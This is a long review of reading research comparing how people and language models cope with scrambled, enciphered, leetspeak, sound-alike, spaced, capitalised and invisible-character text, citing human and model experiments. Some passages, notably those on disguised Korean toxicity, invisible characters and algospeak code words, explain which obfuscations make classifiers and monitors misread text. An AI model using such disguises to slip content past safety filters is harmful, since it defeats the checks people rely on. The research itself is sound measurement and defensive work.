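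The similarity may have different causes in people and models. The last letter helps people partly because of the blank space beside it, which a language model does not see. A model reads from left to right, and a swap at the end of a word can leave the first token largely intact, as when *doctor* becomes *doct* and *ro*. This would explain why errors at the end do less harm, but neither study tested this explanation.

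People and models differ more clearly on reversed words. Once people notice the rule, they can read each word letter by letter from the end, which is slow but far easier than solving an anagram. All the models in the table did worse on reversed words than on randomly shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored 51.3 percent on shuffled words and 3.6 percent on reversed ones, possibly because a random shuffle preserves the relative order of half of all letter pairs on average, while reversal preserves none. But the difficulty also depends on the task, since GPT-4o did better on common-sense questions with reversed words (65.1 percent) than with shuffled ones (56.7 percent).

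Internal scrambling increased the number of tokens in GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompts by 46.5 percent and its response time by 18 percent. As a further parallel with people, Yu and colleagues compare these increases to the extra fixations of human readers. The comparison is loose, because a tokenizer produces the extra tokens before the model processes the text, whereas human readers make extra fixations because a word is hard to recognise.

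### Newer models and small errors

Despite GPT-4's success, results from August 2026 show that disordered letters still impair leading models, at least when the model has to reason about what it reads. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, light letter swaps lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 13 percentage points, while its accuracy on yes-or-no questions was stable. On Chinese mathematics problems, keyboard slips lowered accuracy by 30 points.

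When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, keyboard slips in the text lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points, 1.6 times the drop without reasoning. Its accuracy on clean text was about the same either way. Extra thinking time helps people with difficult words, so one would expect reasoning to make the drop smaller.

These losses are compatible with GPT-4's 96 percent recovery. Every correct letter raises the recovery rate, whereas a single misread word can lead to a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Keyboard slips also remove information that scrambling keeps, because they replace letters. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) similarly distinguishes recognising scrambled text from rebuilding its one exact original form, which a model may fail to do even if it recognises the text.

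### Ciphers and standard encodings

A scrambled word still contains its original letters. Ciphers and encodings usually replace them by a fixed rule, so theories of human letter coding predict that people will not recognize the words. People can decode some of these texts symbol by symbol, but they cannot read them at sight.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) provides short and long texts in nine ciphers and encodings, graded by difficulty. The easy ones include the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same distance along the alphabet, Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, and Morse code. The medium ones, Vigenère and Playfair, can replace the same letter with different letters in different places. The hard ones are RSA and AES, two modern encryption systems. Failure on those two is weak evidence about reading ability, because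 no reader can undo them without the key.

Models can read familiar ciphers but fail on most others. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) reports that, in tests on harmless text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the easy ciphers, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All three struggled with the medium and hard ciphers, and also with Bacon's cipher, an easy one that writes each letter as a group of five symbols of two kinds.

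The study concludes that models understand only the methods that occur in their training data. The results fit this explanation, but Bacon's cipher is a poor test of it because the cipher is rare on the internet and also made the texts nearly eight times as long in tokens. Either the rarity or the length could have caused the failure.

Base64 gives better evidence, because it is complicated but common. It is not a letter-for-letter code. A computer stores each ordinary character as eight binary digits, and Base64 joins these into one long string, cuts the string into groups of six and writes a symbol for each group. Three characters therefore become four symbols, and each of the two middle symbols depends on two neighbouring characters:

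| Word | Stored digits, cut into sixes | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| *cat* | 011000 110110 000101 110100 | Y2F0 |
| *act* | 011000 010110 001101 110100 | YWN0 |

Swapping the first two letters of *cat* replaces the two middle symbols of its Base64 encoding with new ones. A reader who knew only what each letter usually looks like in Base64 would soon get lost. Yet the models tested in *base64bench* decoded Base64 impressively well without tools.

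The blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* gives a plausible reason. Web pages contain a lot of Base64, and understanding it helps a model predict their text. The same reasoning applies to the thirteen-place shift that Sweigart's "instant" models could read, since people have long used it online to hide spoilers and punchlines. Proving this directly would require counting how often each encoding appears in a model's training data, which developers rarely publish.

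If this explanation is right, human reading data cannot predict which encodings a model can read. How strange the text looks and how hard a person would find it to decode would not matter. Two models trained on different data could also understand different encodings.

### An unknown substitution cipher

Models fail most clearly on a cipher that none of them could have seen in training. To test how models learn new languages from a prompt, *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) uses invented languages, made by replacing each letter of a real language with another, vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants. In one of them, the French words *Ceci est une* became *Qâqi âlz ùsâ*.

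A Caesar cipher on the English alphabet has only 25 possible shifts, so a reader can try them all. With 5 vowels and 21 consonants, the method used in *RASHID* has 5! × 21! possible keys, or about 6 × 10²¹, so a reader has to find the key from patterns in the text, such as frequent letters or letters that repeat within a word.

Bafna and colleagues had to make sure that the models were not simply decoding the text, so they asked GPT-5.1 to try. They gave it 150 inputs made from Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish, and told it to work in four steps:

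1. Guess the original language.
2. Guess the method of encipherment.
3. Decipher the text.
4. Translate the result into English.

GPT-5.1 usually failed at the first step, identifying the language. It consistently guessed English for four of the languages, and often recognised only Polish. Its deciphered text scored below 5 out of 100 for overlap with the original in every language, even when it guessed the language correctly.

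The English translations looked better when the prompt included word meanings and translated examples. With that help, they averaged 36 on another overlap score, compared with 61 for translations of the normal text. Without it, the score fell to 23, slightly below the 26 that GPT-5.1 got when it tried to translate the enciphered text with no help.

People who solve substitution ciphers in newspapers know the language and can take as long as they like, whereas GPT-5.1 had to identify the language from passages of about a paragraph. Bafna and colleagues allow that a model might succeed with more text, more specific instructions or suitable training, and developers have since released stronger models. The result shows that GPT-5.1 could not read an unfamiliar cipher on sight, as it might read Base64, but leaves open whether a model could break one given enough text and time.

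## Look-alike letters and sound-alike spellings

People can read *M4T3R14L* as *material* because the digits look like the letters they replace, and *brane* as *brain* because the two words sound the same. Neither spelling requires a key, unlike a cipher whose characters have no connection to the letters they replace. A language model that receives only text has no access to images or sound, so it may read such spellings quite differently from the way people do.

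### Digits that look like letters

In *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008) used masked priming to test whether leet, the internet practice of writing words with digits, affects the first moments of reading. They flashed *M4T3R14L* before MATERIAL and compared it with a control, *M5T6R28L*, which has the same letters and number of digits, but the digits look nothing like the letters they replace. The look-alike digits sped people up almost as much as the intact word did, while the control digits helped little more than wrong letters (*MOTURUOL*).

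*Visual similarity effects on masked priming* (Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the comparison with 37 students and 120 seven-letter words, and added primes with look-alike letters. The primes appeared for 40 milliseconds in capitals, and the targets were in lowercase, so a prime could not help merely by overlapping with the target on the screen.

| Prime for *abandon* | Replacements | Response time | Speed-up |
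|---|---|---|---|
| *ABANDON* | None | 504 ms | 53 ms |
| *484NDON* | Similar digits | 509 ms | 48 ms |
| *HRHNDON* | Similar letters | 519 ms | 38 ms |
| *DWDNDON* | Dissimilar letters | 527 ms | 30 ms |
| *676NDON* | Dissimilar digits | 530 ms | 27 ms |
| *PRODUCT* | Unrelated word | 557 ms | – |

Look-alike digits produced about 90 percent of the speed-up that the intact word did, and the 5-millisecond difference between them was not reliable. Responses were 21 milliseconds faster with similar digits than with dissimilar ones. They were only 8 milliseconds faster with similar letters than with dissimilar ones, and that difference was also not reliable.

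To rule out the obvious explanation, that a 4 looks more like an A than an H does, the researchers flashed single characters and had the students choose between the right character and its substitute. The students confused letters with their look-alike digits about as often as with their look-alike letters. However, they were wrong more than 40 percent of the time in every condition, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

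### Why a 4 passes for an A

Kinoshita and colleagues explain the result with the Bayesian account of reading, in which a reader weighs the possible letters against each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the likelihood of what the reader glimpses is 0.6 for the character on the screen, 0.3 for a similar-looking letter, and close to 0 for anything else. If the screen shows an H, the plausible candidates are H and A. When both are equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is 0.3 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or one third. If the screen shows a 4, a reader who expects only letters does not consider the digit, so A is the only plausible candidate and its probability is close to 1.

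A rival explanation is that the brain's letter detectors permanently suppress each other more strongly than they suppress digit detectors. Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2015) distinguished the two explanations in *Context-dependent similarity effects in letter recognition*. They showed students a string such as ABI for a second, then a brief prime, then a target, and asked whether the target matched the first string. For 22 students, the targets that didn't match contained letters that looked like those in the first string, as in HRL, so they had to tell A from H. For the other 25, those targets contained quite different letters, as in CZE.

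Similar letters in the prime had no advantage over dissimilar ones (−2 milliseconds) for students who had to tell the look-alikes apart, but a 30-millisecond advantage for students who did not have to. Similar digits had a large advantage in both groups (47 and 41 milliseconds). Permanent suppression between letters would have had the same effect in both groups, so these results favour the Bayesian account.

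The prime *V35Z3D* helped people match the string VESZED, but *9ES7E2* did not help them match 935732. This asymmetry supported another proposal, that the brain corrects odd shapes towards letters but not towards digits. But according to Kinoshita and colleagues, a later study found that the asymmetry disappeared when the strings had only four characters, or when random letters replaced the pronounceable ones. The original difference apparently arose because people struggled to keep six random digits in mind.

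If the Bayesian account is right, look-alike digits should be harder to read as letters wherever real digits are likely. A 4 on a licence plate could easily be a real digit, so a reader has little reason to take it for an A.

### Letters that look like other letters

By the arithmetic above, an H should still help people recognise an A slightly, because one third is greater than zero. More sensitive experiments did find a small effect. Marcet and colleagues showed 30 Spanish speakers the word *neutral* after one of three primes. The participants responded in 593 milliseconds after *NEUTRAL*, 601 after *NEVTRAL*, in which V resembles U, and 608 after *NEZTRAL*, in which Z does not.

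That 7-millisecond difference is almost the same as the 8-millisecond difference that Kinoshita and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Marcet and colleagues could detect a smaller effect because they collected about 2,400 responses to each kind of prime, roughly three times as many as Kinoshita and colleagues. The two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, although Kinoshita and colleagues replaced three or more letters per word and Marcet and colleagues replaced only one.

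Some studies found no effect of appearance, but they tested uppercase and lowercase forms of the same letters, not look-alike substitutes. Bowers and colleagues (1998) found that *kiss* primed KISS no more than *edge* primed EDGE, although *kiss* looks much more like its uppercase form than *edge* does. Readers have learned that *e* and E are the same letter, so either form fully identifies it. Because 4 is not a form of A, it can stand in for A only by looking like it.

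Look-alikes can also replace one letter with two, or two with one. In *Breaking the boundaries*, Fernández-López, Perea and Marcet (2023) describe an experiment in which *docurnent*, with *rn* in place of *m*, primed DOCUMENT about as well as the correct spelling. In their own experiment, they joined the *i* and *r* of *virtual* into one new character. Thirty students responded about as fast after this prime as after the intact word, and around 10 milliseconds faster than after *vrtual*, which lacks the *i*. But in a follow-up with 20 students, the joined character was not reliably better than *vitual*, which lacks the *r*, so readers may have picked up the *i* and missed the *r*.

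However, strong priming does not make a text easy to read. In Rayner and Kaiser's experiment with whole sentences, replacing letters inside words with similar-looking ones doubled the reading time.

### Misspellings that sound right

People use the sounds of words even when they read silently. Psychologists study this with pseudohomophones, nonwords such as *brane* that sound like real words. In *The role of phonology in lexical access in teenagers*, Blythe, Dickins and colleagues (2020) recorded the eye movements of 88 teenagers, 32 of whom had a history of dyslexia. Each sentence they read contained a correct word (*cheese*), a misspelling that sounded the same (*cheeze*) or a misspelling that changed the word's spelling as much but sounded different (*cheene*). The table shows how long the older teenagers without dyslexia (average age 17) looked at the word before moving on to another.

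| Spelling | Example | Time on the word | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | *cheese*, *ball* | 244 ms | – |
| One letter changed, same sound | *cheeze* | 318 ms | 74 ms |
| One letter changed, different sound | *cheene* | 368 ms | 124 ms |
| Two or three letters changed, same sound | *borl* | 349 ms | 105 ms |
| Two or three letters changed, different sound | *bewl* | 417 ms | 173 ms |

Misspellings that kept the word's sound delayed readers about two-fifths less than those that changed it, whether the misspelling was small or large. The first fixation on words like *cheeze* was not reliably longer than on correct words, so most of the delay came from looking at the word again. Across all the teenagers, keeping the sound saved 72 milliseconds. Those with a history of dyslexia read more slowly but benefited from sound about as much as the others.

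The sentences made the intended word easy to guess. In one, Gareth threw "the rugby bewl to his friend", and few readers would need the letters of *bewl* to guess *ball*. Sound is a less reliable guide without such context. In an experiment reported in *Reading with deaf eyes*, people saw only a string such as *phly* and had to click quickly on the matching picture, here a fly. They chose the wrong picture 21 percent of the time.

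A misspelling that is a real word may cause even less trouble. Blythe and colleagues cite earlier experiments with children in which a word with the right sound but the wrong spelling, such as *hear* for *here*, delayed reading by less than 20 milliseconds. For nonwords such as *cherch*, the delay was longer, though still below 200 milliseconds. The very short delay for real words suggests that children often silently corrected them, reading the wrong word as the right one without noticing, but reading times alone cannot prove this.

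Text-message spellings use sound in a less regular way. The 8 in *gr8* stands for the sound of its name, whereas the 8 in *484NDON* replaces a B because it looks like one. Many people have seen *gr8* often enough to know it as a spelling of its own. The delays measured for *cheeze* and *borl*, which readers had to work out on the spot, are therefore a poor guide to how people read familiar abbreviations. A reader who knows *gr8* probably loses less time on it, and one who has never seen it may lose more.

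How much sound helps readers also depends on the writing system. In *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave people Chinese sentences in which a word's first character was correct, lacked a stroke, or was replaced by a look-alike or by a character with the same sound. The same-sound characters disrupted reading most. Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so sound probably narrows down the intended word much less than it does in English.

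### What a text model receives

Look-alike characters have different computer codes, as with the Latin and Cyrillic *a*. The same is true of the decorative alphabets that many programs offer, in which *love* becomes *𝕝𝕠𝕧𝕖*. A person sees the same word in an unusual typeface. In Unicode, the standard that assigns the codes, the two versions have no character in common:

| Version | First letter | Second | Third | Fourth |
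|---|---|---|---|---|
| *love* | U+006C | U+006F | U+0076 | U+0065 |
| *𝕝𝕠𝕧𝕖* | U+1D55D | U+1D560 | U+1D567 | U+1D556 |

The decorative version also takes up sixteen bytes instead of four, because UTF-8, the usual way of storing text on the web, uses one byte for an ordinary English letter and four for each of these decorative letters. Many tokenizers build their tokens from bytes. They typically have a single token for *love* but may split *𝕝𝕠𝕧𝕖* into many pieces, all unrelated to that token.

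Those pieces don't indicate that the two words look alike. The model can learn the connection in training, since people use decorative letters on social media, or infer it from context. For example, context makes the last word easy to guess in "No matter what, love is *𝕝𝕠𝕧𝕖*!" (adapted from *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro, 2025). The decorative alphabet also has a regular pattern, because its codes follow alphabetical order, as ordinary letters' codes do. A single look-alike borrowed from another alphabet has no such pattern.

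The rarity of a look-alike should therefore matter a great deal to a model and hardly at all to a person. The spelling *docurnent* separates them in another way. People can easily mistake *rn* for *m*, while a text model receives two ordinary letters in the wrong place, as in any other misspelling. (A model that receives the text as a picture has shapes to work from, so this argument does not apply to it.)

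Software can replace some look-alikes with ordinary letters before the text reaches a model. Di Cristofaro describes a standard Unicode procedure that does this for decorative letters, but it also turns 2⁵ into 25. It does not merge separate characters that look alike, such as the digit 1 and the letter *l* in some typefaces. Unicode has a separate list of these.

Sound-alike spellings pose a similar problem because a text model has no access to sound. It has to learn from text that *brane* and *brain* sound the same. But people often misspell words as they sound, so a model should have learned the common sound-alike spellings from web text, just as it has learned typos such as *teh*.

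### Disguised Korean

The clearest comparison between kinds of disguise comes from Korean. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, built the KOTOX dataset from 2,294 pairs of sentences, one toxic and one neutral. They disguised each pair in three ways, using rules they derived from real online reviews. They then trained HateBERT, a small classifier, on the disguised sentences and measured how often it misjudged new ones. Most of the English examples in the table are theirs.

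| Kind of change | English equivalent | Share misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | *krazy kat* | 0.27 |
| Shape | *sp33ch* | 0.29 |
| Other scripts or languages | *see you mañana* | 0.29 |
| Order and spacing | *fnuny sentnece* | 0.35 |
| Added symbols | Emojis between the words | 0.36 |

The classifier performed better on text with sound-alike spellings or look-alike letters than on text with changed structure or added symbols. This suggests that replacing characters is not necessarily the most damaging change, even for a model without visual or audio input. The difference between the sound-alike and look-alike results is too small to support any conclusion.

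Even the larger differences are uncertain. Each disguised sentence combined two to four kinds of change, so an error counted under "sound" may have had another cause. HateBERT also handles Korean poorly, because it is a 2018 model, BERT, trained further on English Reddit posts. A current monitor might fail on different changes.

Another classifier in the same study, the multilingual model XLM-R, was first trained on plain Korean. It then scored 95 out of 100 on plain sentences but only 54 on disguised ones. (The score, F1, penalises both missed toxic sentences and false alarms.) After training on disguised sentences, it scored 90 on them. Most of its initial difficulty therefore came from unfamiliarity with the disguises, as one would expect if models have to learn which spellings stand for which words.

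A classifier may reach the correct verdict by recognising a single insult, without understanding the sentence. Lee and colleagues tested understanding more directly by asking people and models to restore the original text. Three native Korean speakers scored 82 out of 100 on average for overlap with the original letter sequences. GPT-4.1 scored 53 after seeing five examples, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 36 after training on the dataset. The gap was narrower for similarity in meaning, where they scored 96, 87 and 78 respectively. The readers clearly understood text that the models of 2025 could only partly restore, though the gap may now be smaller because developers have since released much stronger models.

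### From altered spellings to code words

A code word, unlike a respelling, gives no clue to the original word in its shape or sound. Colleagues planning a surprise party might call it "the audit", which is spelled correctly but neither looks nor sounds like *party*. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini recovered the original words from most altered and phonetic spellings at every level tested, but failed on most code words beyond about one replacement per sentence.

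Reading research has little to offer on code words because it explains how people get from the marks on a page to a word. Anyone can read *audit* at a glance, but to understand it here, they have to know about the party or guess from the rest of the conversation.

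## Changed spacing and capitals, missing and added characters

Text can become hard to read even when its letters keep their shapes and order. Spaces may disappear or appear between letters, letters may be capitalized at random, and single characters may be missing or added. Some of these changes hardly affect people but completely change the tokens a model receives.

### Text without spaces

In *Reading without spaces*, Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019) measured how much readers of French depend on spaces. Thirty-two people silently read seven-word sentences with and without spaces. In half of the sentences, three words had two neighbouring consonants swapped. Another twenty people read the same sentences aloud.

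| Sentences | Silent reading time | Rated difficulty (0 to 100) | Speed aloud (words a minute) | Words read correctly aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces, correct spelling | 1.88 s | 1 | 157 | 99% |
| Spaces, swapped letters | 2.11 s | 19 | 133 | 94% |
| No spaces, correct spelling | 3.20 s | 30 | 103 | 85% |
| No spaces, swapped letters | 3.50 s | 69 | 72 | 70% |

Removing the spaces from correctly spelled sentences made them take 71 percent longer to read silently. Earlier studies had found slowdowns of about 40 to 70 percent. Spaces guide the eyes and show where each word begins and ends, so readers of unspaced text make shorter eye movements and look at each word for longer. They apparently have to recognise a word before they can tell where it ends.

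If so, anything that makes words harder to recognise should do more harm in unspaced text. Mirault and colleagues conclude that swapping letters does more harm there, but their evidence from silent reading is weak. Swaps added 306 milliseconds to the reading time for unspaced sentences and 232 to the time for spaced ones, but the percentage increase was slightly smaller for unspaced sentences (10 percent against 12). The results for reading aloud are clearer. Swaps lowered reading speed by 30 percent without spaces and by 15 percent with them.

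A time limit explains part of the drop in accuracy. Each seven-word sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, and a person reading at 72 words a minute gets through fewer than five words in that time. Many of the words counted as errors were probably ones that the readers never reached.

What readers are used to also matters. Thai is written with an alphabet but without spaces between words, and Mirault and colleagues cite a study in which swapped letters disrupted Thai readers no more without spaces than with them. Adding spaces still helped the Thai readers.

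Altıntaş and colleagues removed the spaces from simple English questions and gave them to their fourteen small models, which differ only in their tokenizers. The models lost an average of 17 percent of their accuracy. The loss is moderate, probably because a tokenizer can often still find familiar words in a run of letters. A space in the wrong place can be more misleading. In Turkish, *gün sayısı* means "day count", but moving the space one letter to the right (*güns ayısı*) makes several tokenizers produce the piece *ay*, which means "moon" or "month".

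### Letters with spaces between them

Spacing out the letters of a word, as in *d o c t o r*, harms models far more than removing spaces does. The fourteen models lost an average of 64 percent of their accuracy, and none lost less than 53 percent. They had answered about 95 percent of the normal English questions correctly, so they probably got about a third of the spaced ones right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing among the four options.

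Most tokenizers split text at spaces before looking for tokens within each piece, so no token can cover two letters with a space between them. *Doctor* with spaces between its letters therefore becomes six single-letter tokens. This doesn't necessarily prevent a model from understanding the word, since Qwen 2.5 7B kept most of its performance when Zheng and colleagues gave it one character per token. But that text contained no extra spaces, and Qwen is larger and had much more training than the fourteen models.

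Spaces between letters can make simpler programs fail completely. Language identifiers determine which language a text is in, often as the first step in processing it. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) tested four widely used identifiers on disguised text, using the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. All four scored above 0.70 on English text with digits in place of letters, as in *n00b*. On English text with spaces between the letters, one scored 0.12 and the other three 0, although all four were almost perfect on the original sentences.

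This is probably because these programs depend on n-grams, short sequences of neighbouring characters such as *th* and *ing*, which are common in English. A digit changes only the n-grams that contain it, while a space after every letter breaks up all of them. The program then has almost no usable n-grams, even though every letter is still present and in order.

People often see widely spaced letters on book covers and signs, but they seem to need wider gaps between words than between letters. Mirault and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and Eisler in which the gaps between letters were as wide as those between words. Swapped letters slowed readers much more in this text than in normal text. Letter-spaced text should therefore be fairly easy to read if it has clear gaps between words, while text without them probably reads like unspaced text.

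### Capitals

Text in mIxEd CaSe looks strange but slows people only modestly. The priming experiments suggest that this is because readers treat capital and lowercase forms as the same letters from very early on, since they recognise DESIGN much faster after a glimpse of *design*.

A tokenizer treats capital and lowercase letters as different characters. A common word usually has tokens for its ordinary capitalisations, but hardly any tokenizer will have a token for *hElLo*, so the tokenizer splits the word into pieces.

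Capitalising the English questions lowered the accuracy of the models of Altıntaş and colleagues by 14 percent on average. The drop was 32 percent with the tokenizer from XGLM, a multilingual model. Accuracy rose slightly with TokenMonster, a tokenizer designed to represent a word in much the same way with or without capitals.

*Going Deeper With Memories* (Khadangi, 2026) included mixed case, which the earlier test did not, in a comparison of five small models that read bytes instead of tokens. The comparison used HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the right ending for a short passage from four options. Random capitals lowered the models' scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points, while all capitals lowered them by at most 0.5.

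These drops are small in absolute terms because the models were weak. They scored 29 to 30 percent on normal text, where guessing gives 25, so random capitals removed between a fifth and two-fifths of their advantage over guessing. Scores varied by about 0.4 points between training runs, so the pattern across all five models is better evidence than any single figure. None of the models had a tokenizer, so the way tokenizers split words at capitals cannot be the only reason mixed case causes trouble.

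### Missing and added letters

People overlook some missing and added letters much more often than others. Adelman and Trifonova asked 88 students whether strings of letters were real English words. Some of the strings were nonwords made by removing one letter from a real word or adding one to it.

| Change | Example from *rejects* | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Added letter that the word already contains | *rejectcs* | 69.0% |
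| Missing letter that occurs twice in the word | *rjects* | 75.7% |
| Missing letter that occurs once | *rejecs* | 87.8% |
| Added letter that is new to the word | *rejectas* | 93.7% |

The students accepted nearly a third of the strings like *rejectcs* as real words, compared with 6 percent of those like *rejectas*. Every letter in *rejectcs* also appears in *rejects*, so none stands out as foreign. The students were looking for non-words, which should have made them more careful than usual, so people probably correct such errors silently more often in ordinary reading. Adelman and Trifonova suggest that readers rarely check spelling at all, since they often fail to notice misspellings even when these slow them down.

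There is no reason to expect a tokenizer to handle *rejectcs* better than *rejectas*, because either extra letter can break up the original token. In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, deleting characters from English questions lowered accuracy by an average of 13 percent, and repeating letters for emphasis lowered it by 21 percent. Emphatic spellings like *sooo* can add several letters, so the second figure isn't directly comparable with the experiment on people.

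Typos can mislead models even when they don't break up tokens. Changing *week* to *weak* in "The number of days in a week is" led six of the fourteen models to a wrong answer, although each word has its own token. Most people would know what the writer meant.

Some added characters make a text clearer for people. Written Farsi usually leaves out the marks for short vowels, and a writer can add them to show how a word sounds. Adding these marks reduced the models' accuracy by 41 percent, presumably because the models had seen few texts that included them. Formatting symbols can also make text harder for models to understand. All fourteen models recognised *m^3* as a unit of volume, but only eight did when it stood between the dollar signs that mark a formula in scientific documents. When the 3 also had curly brackets around it, only two did.

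Larger models lose less accuracy to ordinary typing noise. Altıntaş and colleagues trained three models of different sizes with the same tokenizer. When English questions contained noise, the model with 300 million parameters lost 20 percent of its accuracy, the one with 1 billion lost 15 percent, and the one with 7 billion lost 9 percent. Twenty existing models, most of which had much more training, lost an average of 6 percent. These questions were very simple, though, and a misread word is more likely to cause a wrong answer on harder tasks.

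### Typing errors in different languages

Typing errors reduce models' accuracy more in some languages than in others. In the fourteen models, replacing letters with those on neighbouring keys reduced accuracy by 18 percent in English and Italian, 24 percent in Turkish and 26 percent in Farsi. Turkish builds long words from many parts, and most tokenizers already split Turkish and Farsi words into more pieces than English ones.

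Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, found a similar pattern in 18 openly available models. They generated realistic errors based on each language's keyboard layout and the way people type. The errors lowered performance throughout, especially when a model had to reason or write text, and least when it only had to judge how two sentences were logically related.

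The models generally handled misspellings better in languages with plenty of training data, and they did better when translating out of English than into it. Both results suggest that models read misspelled English best, which is probably the misspelled text they have seen most.

The effect of instruction tuning on tolerance for typing errors is less clear. Zhao and colleagues report that tuning improves performance on clean text but may make models more fragile when the text contains errors. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the tuned versions of two small models were slightly more robust than the originals. Both findings may be correct, because the two studies used different tasks and Altıntaş and colleagues averaged over many kinds of distortion, not only typing errors.

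### Invisible characters

Some Unicode characters take up no space on the screen. They have legitimate uses, such as in Farsi, where most letters join to their neighbours and one of these characters keeps two letters apart without a visible gap. In most other scripts, a reader cannot tell whether a text contains such a character.

Invisible characters do not slow human readers at all, because there is nothing to notice, whereas even the mildest letter swap slows reading by about a tenth. A model, however, receives an invisible character as extra input. Most of the fourteen tokenizers keep it as an additional token, and the byte-based one turns it into three bytes. The tokenizers of XGLM and mBERT remove it or replace it with a standard equivalent.

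Invisible characters are the clearest case of a change that doesn't affect human readers but does affect models, though it doesn't always reduce the models' understanding. Adding them to questions raised the models' average accuracy by 1 percent in Chinese but lowered it by 24 percent in Farsi. The Farsi result is harder to interpret because a misplaced invisible character can change how the letters join, which a person might see.

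The results also depended on the tokenizer. Models with Qwen 3's tokenizer lost 38 percent in Farsi and 11 percent in Chinese, while those with mBERT's lost 9 percent in Farsi and nothing in Chinese. Removing the characters does not always prevent a loss, since the model with XGLM's tokenizer still lost 19 percent in Farsi. A monitor and the model it protects may thus receive different input from two texts that look identical to a person.

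### Models that read bytes

A language model can read the bytes in which a computer stores text instead of tokens from a fixed list. A typo then changes a byte or two and leaves the rest of the word unchanged. Byte-level models should therefore handle corrupted text better than token-based ones, and early results supported this. Pagnoni and colleagues' Byte Latent Transformer (2024) scored an average of 8 points higher on distorted versions of the HellaSwag benchmark than a token-based model trained on the same data.

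Later comparisons have been less favourable. Altıntaş and colleagues tested fourteen models, one of which read bytes, using the method of an earlier model, ByT5. The table shows how much accuracy the byte-reading model lost on distorted English questions, alongside the average and the model with TokenMonster.

| Distortion | Average of all fourteen | Bytes (ByT5) | TokenMonster |
|---|---|---|---|
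| Spaces between letters | 64% | 69% | 66% |
| Letters repeated for emphasis | 21% | 11% | 22% |
| Slips onto neighbouring keys | 18% | 19% | 22% |
| Spaces removed | 17% | 18% | 13% |
| Other typing errors, such as *doctro* | 15% | 17% | 8% |
| Capitalised text | 14% | 6% | −3% |
| Characters deleted | 13% | 9% | 4% |

Reading bytes helped with repeated letters, capitals and deletions, but not with the other changes. TokenMonster, which has a fairly small vocabulary of 32,000 English tokens, did better than bytes on five of the seven changes. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it is robust because it splits the same word more consistently than other tokenizers do. The TokenMonster model also had the lowest accuracy on undistorted questions, 76 percent against an average of 84, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

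The comparison is somewhat unfair to the byte-level model, which trained on 100 gigabytes of text while the others trained on between 216 and 477. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, but an English word takes 4.4 tokens on average when each byte is a token, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 for the other tokenizers. However, anyone who trains a byte-level model faces the same disadvantage, because longer sequences take more computation.

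Newer byte-level models reduce this computation by grouping bytes into larger units before most of the processing, which may also bring back some of the weaknesses of tokens. A 1-billion-parameter version of the Byte Latent Transformer lost 6 percent of its accuracy to noise in English, no better than the average of the twenty existing models. In other languages it lost 23 percent, compared with an average of 16. The 1-billion-parameter version of Bolmo, another byte-level model, lost 23 percent in English, and the 7-billion-parameter version lost 11 percent. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that these models learn from their training data where to divide the text, so they may divide unfamiliar text badly.

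Altıntaş and colleagues used a technique that calculates byte-by-byte predictions from an existing token-based model without retraining it. The average loss from all distortions fell from 26 to 17 percent, but accuracy on undistorted questions also fell, from 86 to 65 percent.

Spaced letters remain especially difficult. Khadangi's five byte-level models scored 26 to 27 percent on letter-spaced HellaSwag questions, barely above guessing. A byte-level model receives every letter intact, but a space byte follows each one, and in nearly all of the model's training text a space marked the end of a word.

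Training could change this, and byte-level models are becoming cheaper to make. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, convert existing token-based models in several steps:

1. The new model learns to turn the bytes of each token into the values that the original model stores for that token.
2. It learns to reproduce the original model's predictions.
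3. It learns to divide text where the original tokenizer would.
4. It learns to write its output in bytes as well.

The converted models kept more than 92 percent of the originals' scores on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, after training on about 125 billion bytes. Because they first learn to copy the original tokenizer's divisions, they may inherit some of its trouble with unusual spacing. But a byte-level model can learn to divide spaced-out words differently if its later training includes them, while a token-based model has to use the pieces its tokenizer supplies.

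## Corrupted text read as an image

Many language models, called vision-language models, also accept images. When text arrives as a screenshot or a photographed sign, the model can use the letter shapes, as a person does, so it might tolerate the same distortions. Some image networks trained to name single words match human priming data fairly well. But a vision-language model also predicts which words are likely, as other language models do, and these predictions can override what is in the image.

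### How people cope with warped and rotated letters

CAPTCHAs are distorted words that websites ask visitors to type to prove they are human. In *Deciphering CAPTCHAs*, Hannagan, Ktori and colleagues (2012) asked whether people solve them by slow guesswork or by ordinary fast reading. They ran a masked priming experiment with 24 French speakers. The primes were either in normal print or in CAPTCHA form, with wavy letters tilted by up to 45 degrees.

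People recognised a word faster and more accurately after a CAPTCHA of the same word than after a CAPTCHA of a different word. Printed primes helped more than CAPTCHAs did. Masked primes appear too briefly for guesswork, so at least some of people's tolerance for warped letters comes from the first moments of reading.

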